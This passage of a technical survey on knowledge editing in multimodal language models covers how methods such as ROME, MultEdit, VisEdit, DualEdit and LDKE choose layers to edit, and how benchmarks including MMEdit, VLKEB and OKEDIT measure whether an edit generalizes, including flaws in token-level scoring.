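The percentages describe the layer's output, not the probability of the new answer. Yan and colleagues derive a condition for when a partial change is enough to switch a text model's answer. The share, multiplied by how strongly the full change favors the new answer over the old one, must exceed the old answer's lead plus whatever margin the editor wants. They simplify by assuming that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. Still, the condition explains why an answer can switch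 abruptly as the keys move apart, even though the share declines smoothly. It also means that a strong edit can change the answers for inputs whose keys are only moderately similar.

The layer applies the same matrix at every position, so the edit changes its output at every visual token and every other word as well as at "building", by an amount that depends on each position's key. Step 2 doesn't account for this, because it changes the output at only one position. The edited model may therefore respond somewhat differently than it did during the optimization, even to the original photograph and question.

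### Key similarity in text models

Researchers have measured these similarities in text models, where the key comes from the subject's name. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared the keys that GPT-J produces for a fact's original and rephrased prompts. Over 500 facts, the average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also carried over less well to rephrased questions. In one set of 240 edits, the model gave the new answer to 92.5 percent of rephrased questions after edits at layer 5, but to only 31.7 percent after edits at layer 20. Other things also change with depth, such as the number of layers left to use the edit, so these results don't prove that the less similar keys caused the drop.

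Yan and colleagues have stronger evidence because they changed the keys themselves. In LLaMA-2, replacing a subject's name with an alternative, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually reduced the similarity to less than 0.4 on a normalized version of ROME's measure. ROME's success rate dropped from 100 to 61 percent. They then trained a small add-on module to move the keys of the alternative names toward the edited key, without showing it the new answer. Success rose from 61 to 88 percent for names used in training and from 63 to 76 percent for other names. Accuracy on related facts that the edit should not change fell by only 1.5 points.

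ROME still worked for 61 percent of the alternative names even though their keys were so different. Apparently a modest share of the change is often enough to switch the answer. This helps edits carry over to rephrased questions, but it also lets them leak to subjects with less similar keys.

Different subjects usually have very different keys. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) found that the average similarity between keys was near zero across 200 pairs of subjects in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. But for closely related subjects, such as two versions of the iPhone, the similarity could reach about 0.5, and editing one also affected the other. Yan and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with keys close to those of the subjects in their test set. For Michael Jordan, the closest passage ended in "Kobe", the name of another basketball player.

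Two facts about the same subject have nearly the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) made pairs of edits in GPT-J and found that the similarity between their keys approached 1 when both edits concerned the same subject. The second edit then often undid the first. An edit can also cause wrong answers to questions that merely mention the subject. In an example from He and colleagues, an edit makes the model name the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building. Asked which country the tallest building is in, the model should now answer "France", but it may answer "Eiffel Tower". After edits at layer 5, GPT-J gave the edited answer to about 30 percent of the questions it would otherwise have got right, compared with 3 percent for the unedited model.

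### The same words with a different picture

In these text experiments, the names "Space Needle" and "CN Tower" give the model different inputs at the position where it forms the key. In a question about a photograph, that position holds the word "building" for both towers, so only attention to the visual tokens can make the keys differ. At layer 2, attention has had only two or three layers to do this. The implications for MultEdit are inferred from the formula and from other studies' findings about LLaVA, and have not been measured.

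An edit should carry over to a reworded question if the key at the question's constraint stays similar. "In what city can I find this building?" keeps the same final constraint word and the same picture, so its key is probably close to the original. "Where would I have to travel to see this tower?" has a different word in that position, which makes it more like an alternative name for a subject. Editing the early layer should help, because in the text results keys vary less between phrasings there.

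For new pictures, the outcome depends on what the key mostly reflects:

| What the key at "building" mostly reflects | Another photograph of the Space Needle | The CN Tower, with the same question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The words of the question | Inherits the edit | Also inherits it |
| Details of the edited photograph | Doesn't inherit it | Doesn't inherit it |
| Which tower the picture shows | Inherits the edit | Doesn't inherit it |

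Only the last row describes a change to a fact about the Space Needle. In the first row, the edited model would answer "Paris" for almost any building when asked in the same words. It would still pass a test with new photographs of the Space Needle, so a matching test with other buildings is also needed.

The first row seems the most likely for an edit at layer 2 of LLaVA. Probes that Venhoff and colleagues trained on the question tokens could barely identify the pictured entity from the early layers. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) also reports that, in LLaVA-1.5, responses to an edit that depend on both image and text emerge mainly in deeper layers. But the attention contributions that Basu and colleagues measured suggest that some information about the picture arrives in the first layer. This information may come mostly from the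 bottom of the picture, so it may differ between two photographs of the same tower.

If the keys for different buildings are nearly the same, successive edits will also interfere. Suppose an editor moves the Space Needle to Paris and then, using the same question, the CN Tower to Rome. With keys as close as (3, 4) and (4, 3), the question about the Space Needle would receive 96 percent of the second change, and its answer would probably become "Rome". The same thing happens in text models when two edits concern the same subject, but here the subjects are different buildings.

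A researcher could check this without editing the model by comparing the keys at "building" across many photographs, to see whether two photographs of the same tower produce more similar keys than photographs of different towers. If the difference is small, the researcher could average the key over several photographs of the Space Needle, as ROME averages over prefixes, and estimate $C$ from questions about many other buildings. The inverse of $C$ in ROME's formula would then reduce the influence of whatever the keys of all buildings have in common. This can only work if the keys contain some information about which tower is pictured.

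AlphaEdit is a stricter version of the same protection. Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and remove from the weight change every direction in which these keys have an appreciable component, so the edit has almost no effect on the protected facts. For a multimodal model, the collection would have to include questions about pictures, because the key computed at "this building" in a question about a photograph of the CN Tower may be very different from the key for the words "CN Tower".

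Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* that visual features in the multimodal model BLIP2-OPT vary on a much larger scale than the internal states of the early text layers. If an editing method pools all positions when estimating $C$, the visual tokens dominate the estimate, and the update no longer protects text well. Their method keeps separate statistics for the text layers and for the module that converts images into tokens. MultEdit avoids the problem because it has no $C$, and a version that added one could avoid it by using only keys from the constraint's position.

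### Correcting errors and adding rare landmarks

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on LLaVA in two settings. In the first, they corrected about 450 wrong answers to questions from Multimodal Known, mostly about well-known places, people, brands and companies. In the second, they added facts about rare landmarks from Encyclopedic VQA, a benchmark of detailed questions about things shown in images. A typical question is "In which country is this house located?"

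| | Common questions | Rare landmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean probability of the right answer, edited question | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Same, paraphrased question | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy lost on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

For the common questions, the mean probability of the right answer was 0.07 before the edit. Basu and colleagues compared MultEdit with two kinds of fine-tuning, one that trained all layers on the new answer and one that limited how much the weights could change. MultEdit scored better than both on the edited question, its paraphrases and unrelated questions.

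Basu and colleagues report that MultEdit fixed the model's output for every common question. The paraphrase result, an average probability of 0.76, is also good. This measure is more demanding than ROME's original one, which only required the new answer to be more probable than the old. But an average of 0.76 could mean that nearly all paraphrases worked fairly well, or that three quarters worked perfectly and the rest failed.

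All the generalization tests changed the question and kept the photograph. A language model wrote the paraphrases. Any paraphrase that retained the constraint would have had nearly the same key as the original question, so the formula predicts a high score for it even if the edit has little to do with the pictured landmark. Basu and colleagues did not test a second photograph of the same landmark. The scores are therefore compatible with all three possibilities in the table for what the key reflects.

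The test on unrelated questions can't separate them either. Its questions came from the OK-VQA and film director parts of VQA-Constraints. The constraints in these questions usually end in other words, such as "director", so their keys should differ from the key at "house" or "building". The edited LLaVA could therefore name the same country for every house and still lose only a percent or two on these questions.

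Meng and colleagues had already warned about testing edits to text models on random facts, because an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes in facts about neighboring subjects. They tested MEND, a method that trains a second network to propose weight changes, on GPT-2 XL. On one benchmark, the model's accuracy on random, unrelated facts was 24.2 percent before editing and 24.1 percent after. But on another, the share of neighboring subjects for which the model preferred the true answer fell from 78.1 to 37.9 percent.

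Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in BLIP2-OPT. After they fine-tuned its language model on new facts, BLIP2-OPT scored 76.9 percent on an ordinary test of unrelated inputs but 35.9 percent on a finer test that used content closely linked to the edited fact. The closest equivalent for MultEdit would be to edit the country of one house and then ask the same question about photographs of other houses.

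## Whether tracing shows which layers to edit

Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to choose an early layer of LLaVA to edit, and the edit worked. Other editing methods for multimodal models succeed by changing layers in the second half of the network. Experiments on text models may explain why both approaches work. They show that an edit can succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores it.

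### Tracing and editing in a text model

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, taken from CounterFact, the collection of facts and false alternatives that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. For each fact, they restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest recovery at any token. They then used ROME to write the false answer into a single layer, testing nine layers separately.

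They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{new}}) - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is 0.95 / 0.98, or about 97 percent.

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits work best where the model stores a fact, the correlation should be positive. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the edit score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

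These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. Scores at the other layers varied little, which left little for tracing to predict.

Further experiments make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of change, such as erasing the old answer or strengthening it, and other methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five. In these experiments, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did not help much even with erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should be most useful.

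The clearest positive relationship came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the researchers added noise to the subject's name and fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer anyway. Tracing explained about 3 points of additional variance in this task, so the noisy input seems to link the two procedures.

Averaged over many facts, tracing in GPT models points to early and middle layers, where ROME also works well. But in the study, tracing places many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits at layers 4 to 9 can still change them. Choosing a layer for each fact based on its trace would therefore gain almost nothing over always using the same one. Tracing may be more useful for choosing the token position, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens.

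### MultEdit at different depths

MultEdit works best at layer 2, but Basu and colleagues found that editing middle or late layers also had a non-trivial effect. They made all these edits at the last token of the visual constraint, such as "building", and noted that their results were similar to those of Hase and colleagues.

Editing early layers may work better because LLaVA retrieves the fact there, or because the edit takes effect before the model uses the vector it changes. Attention layers 16 and 17 carry much of the information from the constraint to the last token of the prompt. An edit at layer 2 changes the vector at "building" well before this transfer, while an edit at layer 25 changes it after most of the transfer has happened. Timing explains the results for late layers better than those for middle layers, although a middle-layer edit also leaves the model fewer layers than an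 early edit does to turn the changed vector into an answer.

The comparison also measured only the probability of the new answer to the edited question, so it doesn't show whether an edit at layer 2 carries over to a new photograph better than an edit at layer 15.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives a more general reason for caution. It looks for the best possible edit to a model's internal states at a chosen location, and gives an example in which successful edits seem to be strong evidence for that location even though the localization is clearly wrong.

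### VisEdit and the visual tokens

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, describe VisEdit, an editor that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and alters the visual tokens partway through the network. To choose the layer, they estimated how much each attention and MLP output at the last token contributes to the answer. The final vector at that position is a sum of these outputs, so one can convert each output $r$ into vocabulary scores separately. For an answer token $o$, their measure is

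$$C_o(r) = \sqrt{p_o(r)\,s_o(r)}$$

Here $p_o(r)$ is the probability that $o$ would have if $r$ alone determined the prediction, and $s_o(r)$ is the raw score that $r$ gives to $o$, divided by the largest absolute score in any layer. An output therefore ranks high only if it favors the answer over other words and is large enough to affect the sum.

Deep layers contributed more than shallow ones in LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4, which also uses Vicuna as its backbone. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answers with unrelated words, the contributions fell to about a tenth and no longer rose steadily with depth.

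Chen and colleagues then added noise to one visual token at a time and measured how much the direction of the next attention output at the last token changed. In their LLaVA examples, the most influential tokens in layers 0 to 10 formed no meaningful region of the picture. From layer 19 on, they mostly covered the object in question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first gathers the meaning of the prompt at the last token and then uses it to extract information from the picture.

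This measure counts only direct contributions to the output, so it favors late layers regardless of where the model retrieves a fact. Suppose an early MLP layer adds "Seattle" to the vector at "building", and a later attention layer copies it to the last token. The measure would count the attention layer's contribution but not the MLP layer's. Many of the questions are also about something visible, such as the color of a traffic light. The results are therefore better evidence of when the model uses the picture than of where it recalls facts.

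VisEdit adds a trained module, called an adapter, at layer 18 in LLaVA, 19 in BLIP2-OPT and 17 in MiniGPT-4. For each edit, it runs the model on the photograph, the question and the new answer, and saves the states at that layer. The adapter then uses cross-attention to mix the saved states into the visual tokens of later inputs. Another small network, the influence mapper, sets how much each visual token changes, so that regions unrelated to the edited question change little.

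Chen and colleagues also trained the adapter at other layers of BLIP2-OPT. They tested it on E-VQA, an editing benchmark made from questions about images that models tend to get wrong:

| Layer | New answer given to the edited question (%) | Answers to unrelated image questions unchanged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.1 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
| 15 | 97.7 | 92.2 |
| 19 | 98.8 | 92.3 |
| 25 | 97.5 | 88.6 |
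| 30 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The layer chosen by attribution was the best of those tested, but an adapter at layer 0 changed the edited answer almost as often. This is probably because training lets an adapter at any layer learn a change that suits the layers after it.

The influence mapper mattered more for protecting other answers. When Chen and colleagues removed it in LLaVA, the share of unchanged answers to unrelated image questions fell from 94.1 to 83.8 percent, while success on the edited questions fell only about 3 points. Attribution also helped protect other answers, because training pushes the influence mapper toward the visual tokens that the noise test identifies as important.

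### DualEdit and separate layers for text and image

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, argue that VisEdit neglects the text. Across 1,000 samples in LLaVA-1.5, they found that text tokens received more attention on average than visual tokens, although a few visual tokens also received a lot. Attention to the two kinds of token peaked at different shallow layers. The effect of adding noise to only the text tokens or only the visual tokens also varied by layer. They conclude that an editor should treat text and visual tokens separately, so DualEdit uses one adapter for text at layer 16 and another for visual tokens at layer 19.

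These measurements led Shi and colleagues to use two adapters, but they chose the layers, 16 and 19, by training adapters at various depths and comparing how often the edits succeeded. Neighboring layers performed almost equally well. In BLIP2-OPT, text adapters at layers 16 to 19 succeeded on 97.7 to 97.8 percent of edits, and visual adapters on 95.8 to 96.1 percent.

Larger changes in depth had a clear effect. These results are for BLIP2-OPT on E-VQA with both adapters:

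| Text layer | Visual layer | Gate | New answer given to the edited question (%) | Answers to unrelated image questions unchanged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | No | 93.5 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 5 | No | 96.7 | 26.9 |
| 10 | 10 | No | 98.0 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 19 | No | 98.3 | 72.0 |
| 30 | 30 | No | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 19 | Yes | 98.3 | 99.9 |

On this benchmark, adapters in early layers can produce a new answer almost as reliably as those in middle layers, but they disturb far more unrelated answers. An early change passes through nearly the whole network, and early states may also differ too little between inputs for the adapter to distinguish them. Depth mattered more for edits to image captions, where the earliest pair succeeded on 79.5 percent of edits and the middle pair on 96.9 percent. A new caption is a whole sentence, while many E-VQA answers are only a word or two.

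The gate in the last row turns the adapters off when the cosine similarity between the last-token states of a new input and the edited example is below a threshold. Adding the gate raised the share of unchanged answers by 28 points, compared with 4 points from moving the adapters from layer 10 to layers 16 and 19. Much of the advantage of middle layers might disappear once a gate protects unrelated inputs, but the comparison doesn't include early adapters with a gate.

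### LDKE and layers chosen for each edit

Gu and colleagues change the model's weights, as MultEdit does, but choose the layers separately for each edit. Their method, LDKE (Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing), takes the vector at the last token immediately before and after each MLP layer. It converts both vectors into vocabulary probabilities and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the new answer:

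$$c_\ell = \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}})}{P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

A positive score means the MLP layer makes the new answer more likely. The score uses logarithms, so it measures relative change. A layer that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.04 scores 1.39, while one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.60 scores 0.69, even though its absolute effect is ten times as large.

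LDKE selects the highest-scoring layers from the second half of the network. A trained network based on MEND then calculates how to change their weights. Choosing layers for each edit is practical because the scores for all layers come from a single run of the model and take less than 5 milliseconds to compute, whereas causal tracing takes minutes per example.

Causal tracing measures how layers contribute to the original answer, whereas this score measures how they contribute to the new one. To change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, LDKE looks for layers that already push the unedited model toward "Paris". Those layers might promote city names in general and have nothing to do with retrieving "Seattle". When an edit corrects a real mistake, the model may already partly encode the correct answer. The score could then find layers that support that answer, but it still wouldn't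 show which layers produced the error. Researchers could test whether this matters by calculating the same score for the old answer and comparing the resulting edits.

Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing layers. All the test questions in this table are about the edited photograph:

| Layers edited | New answer to the edited question (%) | Correct answers to logically related questions (%) | Answers to unrelated questions unchanged (%) |
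| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last three | 94.8 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Chosen by LDKE's score | 96.0 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

The paper labels these results as Gemma 3, but the first row matches its MEND results for InternVL3.5, so the comparison probably concerns InternVL3.5.

Choosing layers by tracing improved answers to related questions by about 4 points compared with editing the last three layers, and choosing them by LDKE's score added about 1 more point. But on reworded versions of the edited question, LDKE's score gave slightly worse results than the other two methods (91.1 percent, compared with about 93 percent). Gu and colleagues report no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

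The gain on related questions is the best evidence in these studies that localization helps an edit spread beyond the edited question. But the last three layers are a weak baseline, since edits near the end of the network also did poorly in VisEdit and DualEdit. The comparison doesn't include a fixed set of middle layers or layers picked at random from the second half of the network, and either might have produced a similar gain without localization. It also can't test the early layers that Basu and colleagues favor, because LDKE excludes them from the start.

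LDKE also has a gate, placed before the first edited layer. A small trained network transforms the last-token states of the new input and the edited example, and the model uses the edited weights only if the cosine similarity between the results is at least 0.5. The network learns to separate related from unrelated questions about the same picture.

The training matters because unprocessed last-token states poorly distinguish related from unrelated questions about the same picture. In BLIP2-OPT, their average similarity to the edited example was 0.75 for related questions and 0.68 for unrelated ones. After training, the averages were 0.70 and 0.30. DualEdit's gate compares unprocessed states, so its near-perfect protection of unrelated answers on E-VQA may not extend to different questions about the edited picture.

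LDKE's success rate also fell to nearly zero after only ten edits in a row. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the network that calculates the weight changes, which they trained on the original model and which becomes less suitable as the model's weights change.

### Why early and late edits can both work

The four editors differ in more than depth:

| Editor | Signal used to choose layers | Token position of the signal | Layers chosen | Part edited |
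| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultEdit | Causal tracing, then trial edits in layers 0–5 | Visual constraint | Layer 2 in LLaVA | MLP weights |
| VisEdit | Direct contribution to the answer | Last token | Layers 17–19, depending on the model | States of the visual tokens |
| DualEdit | Attention and noise tests, then trial edits | Text and visual tokens separately | Text layer 16, visual layer 19 | States of the text and visual tokens |
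| LDKE | Rise in the new answer's log-probability | Last token | Highest-scoring layers in the second half | MLP weights |

An edit can change a model's answer without affecting the layers that support the old one, because it only has to give the new answer a higher score. Suppose the unedited model gives "Seattle" a raw score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 2. An edit that adds 12 to the score for "Paris" brings it to 14. If these were the only two options, "Paris" would have a probability of about 98 percent, even with the score for "Seattle" still at 10.

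Hase and colleagues propose this kind of override as a hypothesis to explain their results in text models: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they note that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters should matter more than their results suggest.

Part of the answer may be that an edit only needs to come before the computations that use it. MultEdit changes the vector at "building" before the attention layers that carry it to the last token. In LLaVA, VisEdit changes the visual tokens at layer 18, within the range where Cohen and colleagues found that the model still must attend to the image. LDKE can edit an even later layer, because a changed MLP output at the last token doesn't have to move to another position. The failure of adapters at layer 30 in BLIP2-OPT fits this explanation, since little computation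 remains after that layer.

An override may leave the model able to use the old fact when it answers other questions. After an edit makes the model answer "Paris" when asked which city the Space Needle is in, it could still answer "Washington" when asked which state the tower is in. Testing only the edited question would miss this, so a fair test of localization has to include questions whose answers depend on the edited fact, as well as new photographs of the same entity.

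None of the four studies of multimodal editors tested, fact by fact, whether a stronger tracing effect at a layer predicts a better edit there. Researchers could adapt the design of Hase and colleagues by tracing a few hundred facts about pictured entities and editing each one at several layers with the same method. They could then check whether the tracing effect predicts success on new photographs and dependent questions better than the choice of layer alone. The tracing would have to change the pictured entity while keeping the question fixed.

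## How benchmarks test whether an edit generalizes

Researchers test an edit, such as the one that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, by giving the edited model further questions and pictures. The meaning of a high score depends largely on where these test items come from and how researchers compare the answers.

### Six measures for one edit

Let $i_e$ be the edited photograph, $x_e$ the edited question ("Which city is this building located in?") and $y_e$ the new answer ("Paris"). The model $f$ has weights $\theta$ before the edit and $\theta'$ after it. Each measure is the share of $N$ test items that meet a condition:

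$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{item } n \text{ meets the condition}\}$$

| Measure | Condition | Test item for the Space Needle | Answer that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | $f(i_e, x_e; \theta') = y_e$ | Edited photograph and question | "Paris" |
| Text generality | $f(i_e, x_r; \theta') = y_e$ | Edited photograph, "Where would I have to travel to see this tower?" | "Paris" |
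| Image generality | $f(i_r, x_e; \theta') = y_e$ | The tower at night, edited question | "Paris" |
| Text locality | $f(x_l; \theta') = f(x_l; \theta)$ | No picture, "Who wrote *Moby-Dick*?" | Same as before the edit |
| Image locality | $f(i_l, x_l; \theta') = f(i_l, x_l; \theta)$ | The CN Tower, edited question | Same as before the edit |
| Portability | $f(i_e, x_p; \theta') = y_p$ | Edited photograph, "Which country is this building in?" | "France" |

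The subscript $r$ marks a reworded question or a new picture of the same thing, $l$ marks an unrelated input, and $p$ marks a question whose answer $y_p$ depends on the edit. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) adapted the first five measures from text editing for a benchmark called MMEdit. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added portability in *VLKEB*.

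Benchmarks define generality differently. Cheng and colleagues compare the edited model's answer to a variant of the input with its answer to the original input. By that formula, an edit that fails and leaves "Seattle" as the answer to both would score zero on reliability and 100 percent on generality. Later benchmarks compare the answer to the variant with the intended answer instead.

*ComprehendEdit* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2024) points out that locality measures consistency rather than correctness. If the model wrongly placed the CN Tower in Chicago before the edit, it must still output "Chicago" afterwards to pass.

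An edit can score very well on generality by making the model give the new answer to every question. *BalancEdit* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the harmonic mean of text generality, image generality and locality, which is low if any of the three is low. Scores of 99.5, 99.4 and 5.5 have an ordinary average of 68 but a harmonic mean of 15.

### Pictures from an image generator

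MMEdit has two parts, one for questions about images (E-VQA, which the VisEdit and DualEdit studies used) and one for captions (E-IC). Cheng and colleagues took the E-VQA edits from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, choosing entries on which models did poorly. They used the language model ChatGLM to reword the questions. ChatGLM did badly with the short caption prompts, so they replaced those with prompts picked at random from 20 handwritten ones. To get a second picture, they gave captions from the COCO dataset to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The locality questions came from the Natural Questions dataset for text and OK-VQA for images.

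A caption such as "a tall tower above a city" doesn't specify the Space Needle, so a picture generated from it may show another tower. If it does, a model that answers "Paris" passes the image generality test by applying the edit to the wrong building, which would count as a failure in an image locality test. An image generality test that uses generated pictures can therefore pass edits that are triggered by the words "this building" regardless of the picture.

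This problem affects only some E-VQA questions, because most are about visible things. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort the 8,439 questions by type and found 4,854 about recognizing objects, 1,435 about their attributes and 1,213 about counting them. A new picture of a road barrier still shows a barrier, but a new picture of a skyline may show a different number of skyscrapers, and Cheng and colleagues use a skyscraper count as one of their examples.

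Ma and colleagues define image generality but left it out of their experiments because of these shifts in content. Their benchmark, ComprehendEdit, has 17,932 questions in eight tasks, such as counting, reading text and judging spatial relations. They also used a model such as ChatGLM to reword questions, but their example only changes "What color is the floor?" to "What color is the ground?" A model could handle that change and still fail on "Where would I have to travel to see this tower?"

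In place of generated pictures, they test the edited model on real questions from the same source dataset as the edit. They divide these into questions that the model answered wrongly before the edit, $D_{\text{wrong}}$, and questions that it answered correctly, $D_{\text{right}}$. The Knowledge Generalization Index and the Knowledge Preservation Index are the model's accuracy on each group after the edit:

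$$\text{KGI} = \mathbb{E}_{j \in D_{\text{wrong}}}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(i_j, x_j; \theta') = y_j\}, \qquad \text{KPI} = \mathbb{E}_{j \in D_{\text{right}}}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(i_j, x_j; \theta') = y_j\}$$

To save time, they test only the four most similar and four least similar items in each group, judging similarity once by image and once by question. The preservation index is useful for checking whether an edit damages nearby answers. The generalization index is harder to interpret for facts, because there is no reason to expect that correcting the city a model gives for one tower will correct the city it gives for another.

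Guo and colleagues also used generated pictures, but tried to match them to the question. Their dataset, OKEDIT, takes questions from OK-VQA and replaces the answers with false ones. For example, it changes a computer's brand from HP to Lenovo. For each edit, they gave GPT-4 the question and an answer and asked what object the image should contain. They then used an image generator to make ten pictures of that object and GPT-4 to reword the question in ten ways.

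The request to GPT-4 contains only text. Given "Which city is this building located in?" and "Seattle", GPT-4 might well reply "Space Needle", and an image generator can probably draw a tower that famous. But nothing in "In which country is this house located?" and "France" identifies the house, so the generator would draw some French house. The method is therefore most likely to preserve the entity when the answer suggests one famous example, and least likely for the rare landmarks that Basu and colleagues wanted to add.

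The locality items in OKEDIT are a clearer improvement. GPT-4 proposes a third answer close to the original and edited answers, and the image generator makes a matching picture. For an edit from Seattle to Paris, the third answer might be London, with a picture of Big Ben. MMEdit uses random OK-VQA questions, which would rarely be this close to the edit.

Before any edit, MiniGPT-4 scored 72.2 percent on image generality in OKEDIT, compared with 30.4 percent on reliability. An image generality score on this dataset is therefore hard to interpret without the unedited model's score.

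*ReasonEdit* (2026) follows the same approach but uses two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, to generate two images each for every caption. Better generators produce more convincing images, but they can't recover an entity that the caption leaves out.

### Real photographs in VLKEB

Huang and colleagues built VLKEB from a knowledge graph that links each entity to several real images. They used CLIP to pair similar images of the same entity, then checked by hand that each pair showed the entity from different perspectives or with different appearances. They used one image to make the edit and the other to test image generality. Using real photographs avoids the main weakness of generated pictures, which may not show the same entity.

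Starting from image pairs that CLIP rates as similar probably makes the test easier. Two daytime photographs of the Space Needle are more likely to form a pair than a daytime photograph and a nighttime one taken from the other side. A high score shows that an edit carries over to a similar view, but it may be weaker evidence that the edit carries over to an unusual one.

For each entity, GPT-3.5 wrote two versions of a question, such as "What city of Texas is depicted in the image?" and "Which Texas city is seen in the picture?" One version is used for the edit and the other to test text generality. To test image locality, Huang and colleagues chose pictures of other entities that resemble the edited one and asked similar questions about them. The set has 8,174 edits, of which 3,174 are for testing.

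VLKEB edits change which entity the model identifies in a picture, whereas the Paris example changes a fact about the entity. One edit makes the model identify a picture of Wichita Falls, a city in Texas, as Fort Smith. A similar edit for the Space Needle would make the model identify it as the CN Tower. Huang and colleagues chose replacement entities that share many kinds of relation with the original in the graph, so that cities replace cities and people replace people.

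Portability then tests whether the model uses facts about the new entity. If an edit makes the model identify a picture of the footballer Lionel Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo, the model should say that the man plays in Saudi Arabia, not the United States. The 4,819 portability questions require chaining one to four facts. For example, after an edit makes the model identify a pictured actor as Andre Braugher, a three-fact question asks for the time zone of the city where Braugher went to college.

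Long chains produce awkward questions, and the generated wording can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for a country but the expected answer is "English language".

*MMKE-Bench* (2025) tests whether an edit generalizes to new images but not to reworded questions, because it describes entities in free-form text instead of short facts.

### How answers are scored

The condition $f(\dots) = y$ looks like a comparison of whole answers. In practice, many editing studies score answers token by token with teacher forcing, which means that the model always sees the correct earlier tokens of the answer, whatever it would have written itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the score is

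$$\text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\arg\max_w P(w \mid i, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = y_t\Bigr\}$$

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and obtains all the predictions in one run of the model. In free generation, each prediction instead depends on the model's own earlier words, so a mistake can lead to others.

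One answer in VLKEB is "Eastern Time Zone". If each word is one token, a model that would write "Central Time Zone" gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Eastern", and the model correctly predicts "Time" and "Zone". It scores 67 percent, although a user would consider its answer wrong.

Huang and colleagues appear to score this way. Unedited models average 36.8 percent on their portability test because, they explain, the models can predict some of the correct output from the question in a forward pass. An edited model could therefore score 40 percent on portability while making almost no use of the edit.

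In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects results in text models. They tested six editors, including ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many edits at once, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and scored the same edits both in the usual way and in a way closer to ordinary use. Under the second method, average reliability fell from 95.6 to 38.9 percent on QAEdit, a set they made from standard question-answering datasets. It also fell to 43.8 and 55.7 percent on two established editing benchmarks, so QAEdit's new questions can't be the main reason for the drop.

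They then varied the parts of the scoring on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8B. Arranged as a sequence, with each row keeping the changes in the rows above, their reliability results (in percent) are:

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual: teacher forcing, output cut to the answer's length, share of matching tokens | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
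| Put a task instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model generate freely | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
| Have GPT-4o-mini judge the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory module, trails ROME by 8 points under the usual scoring and by 45 points in the last row. The scoring method can therefore change how editors compare as well as how high they all score.

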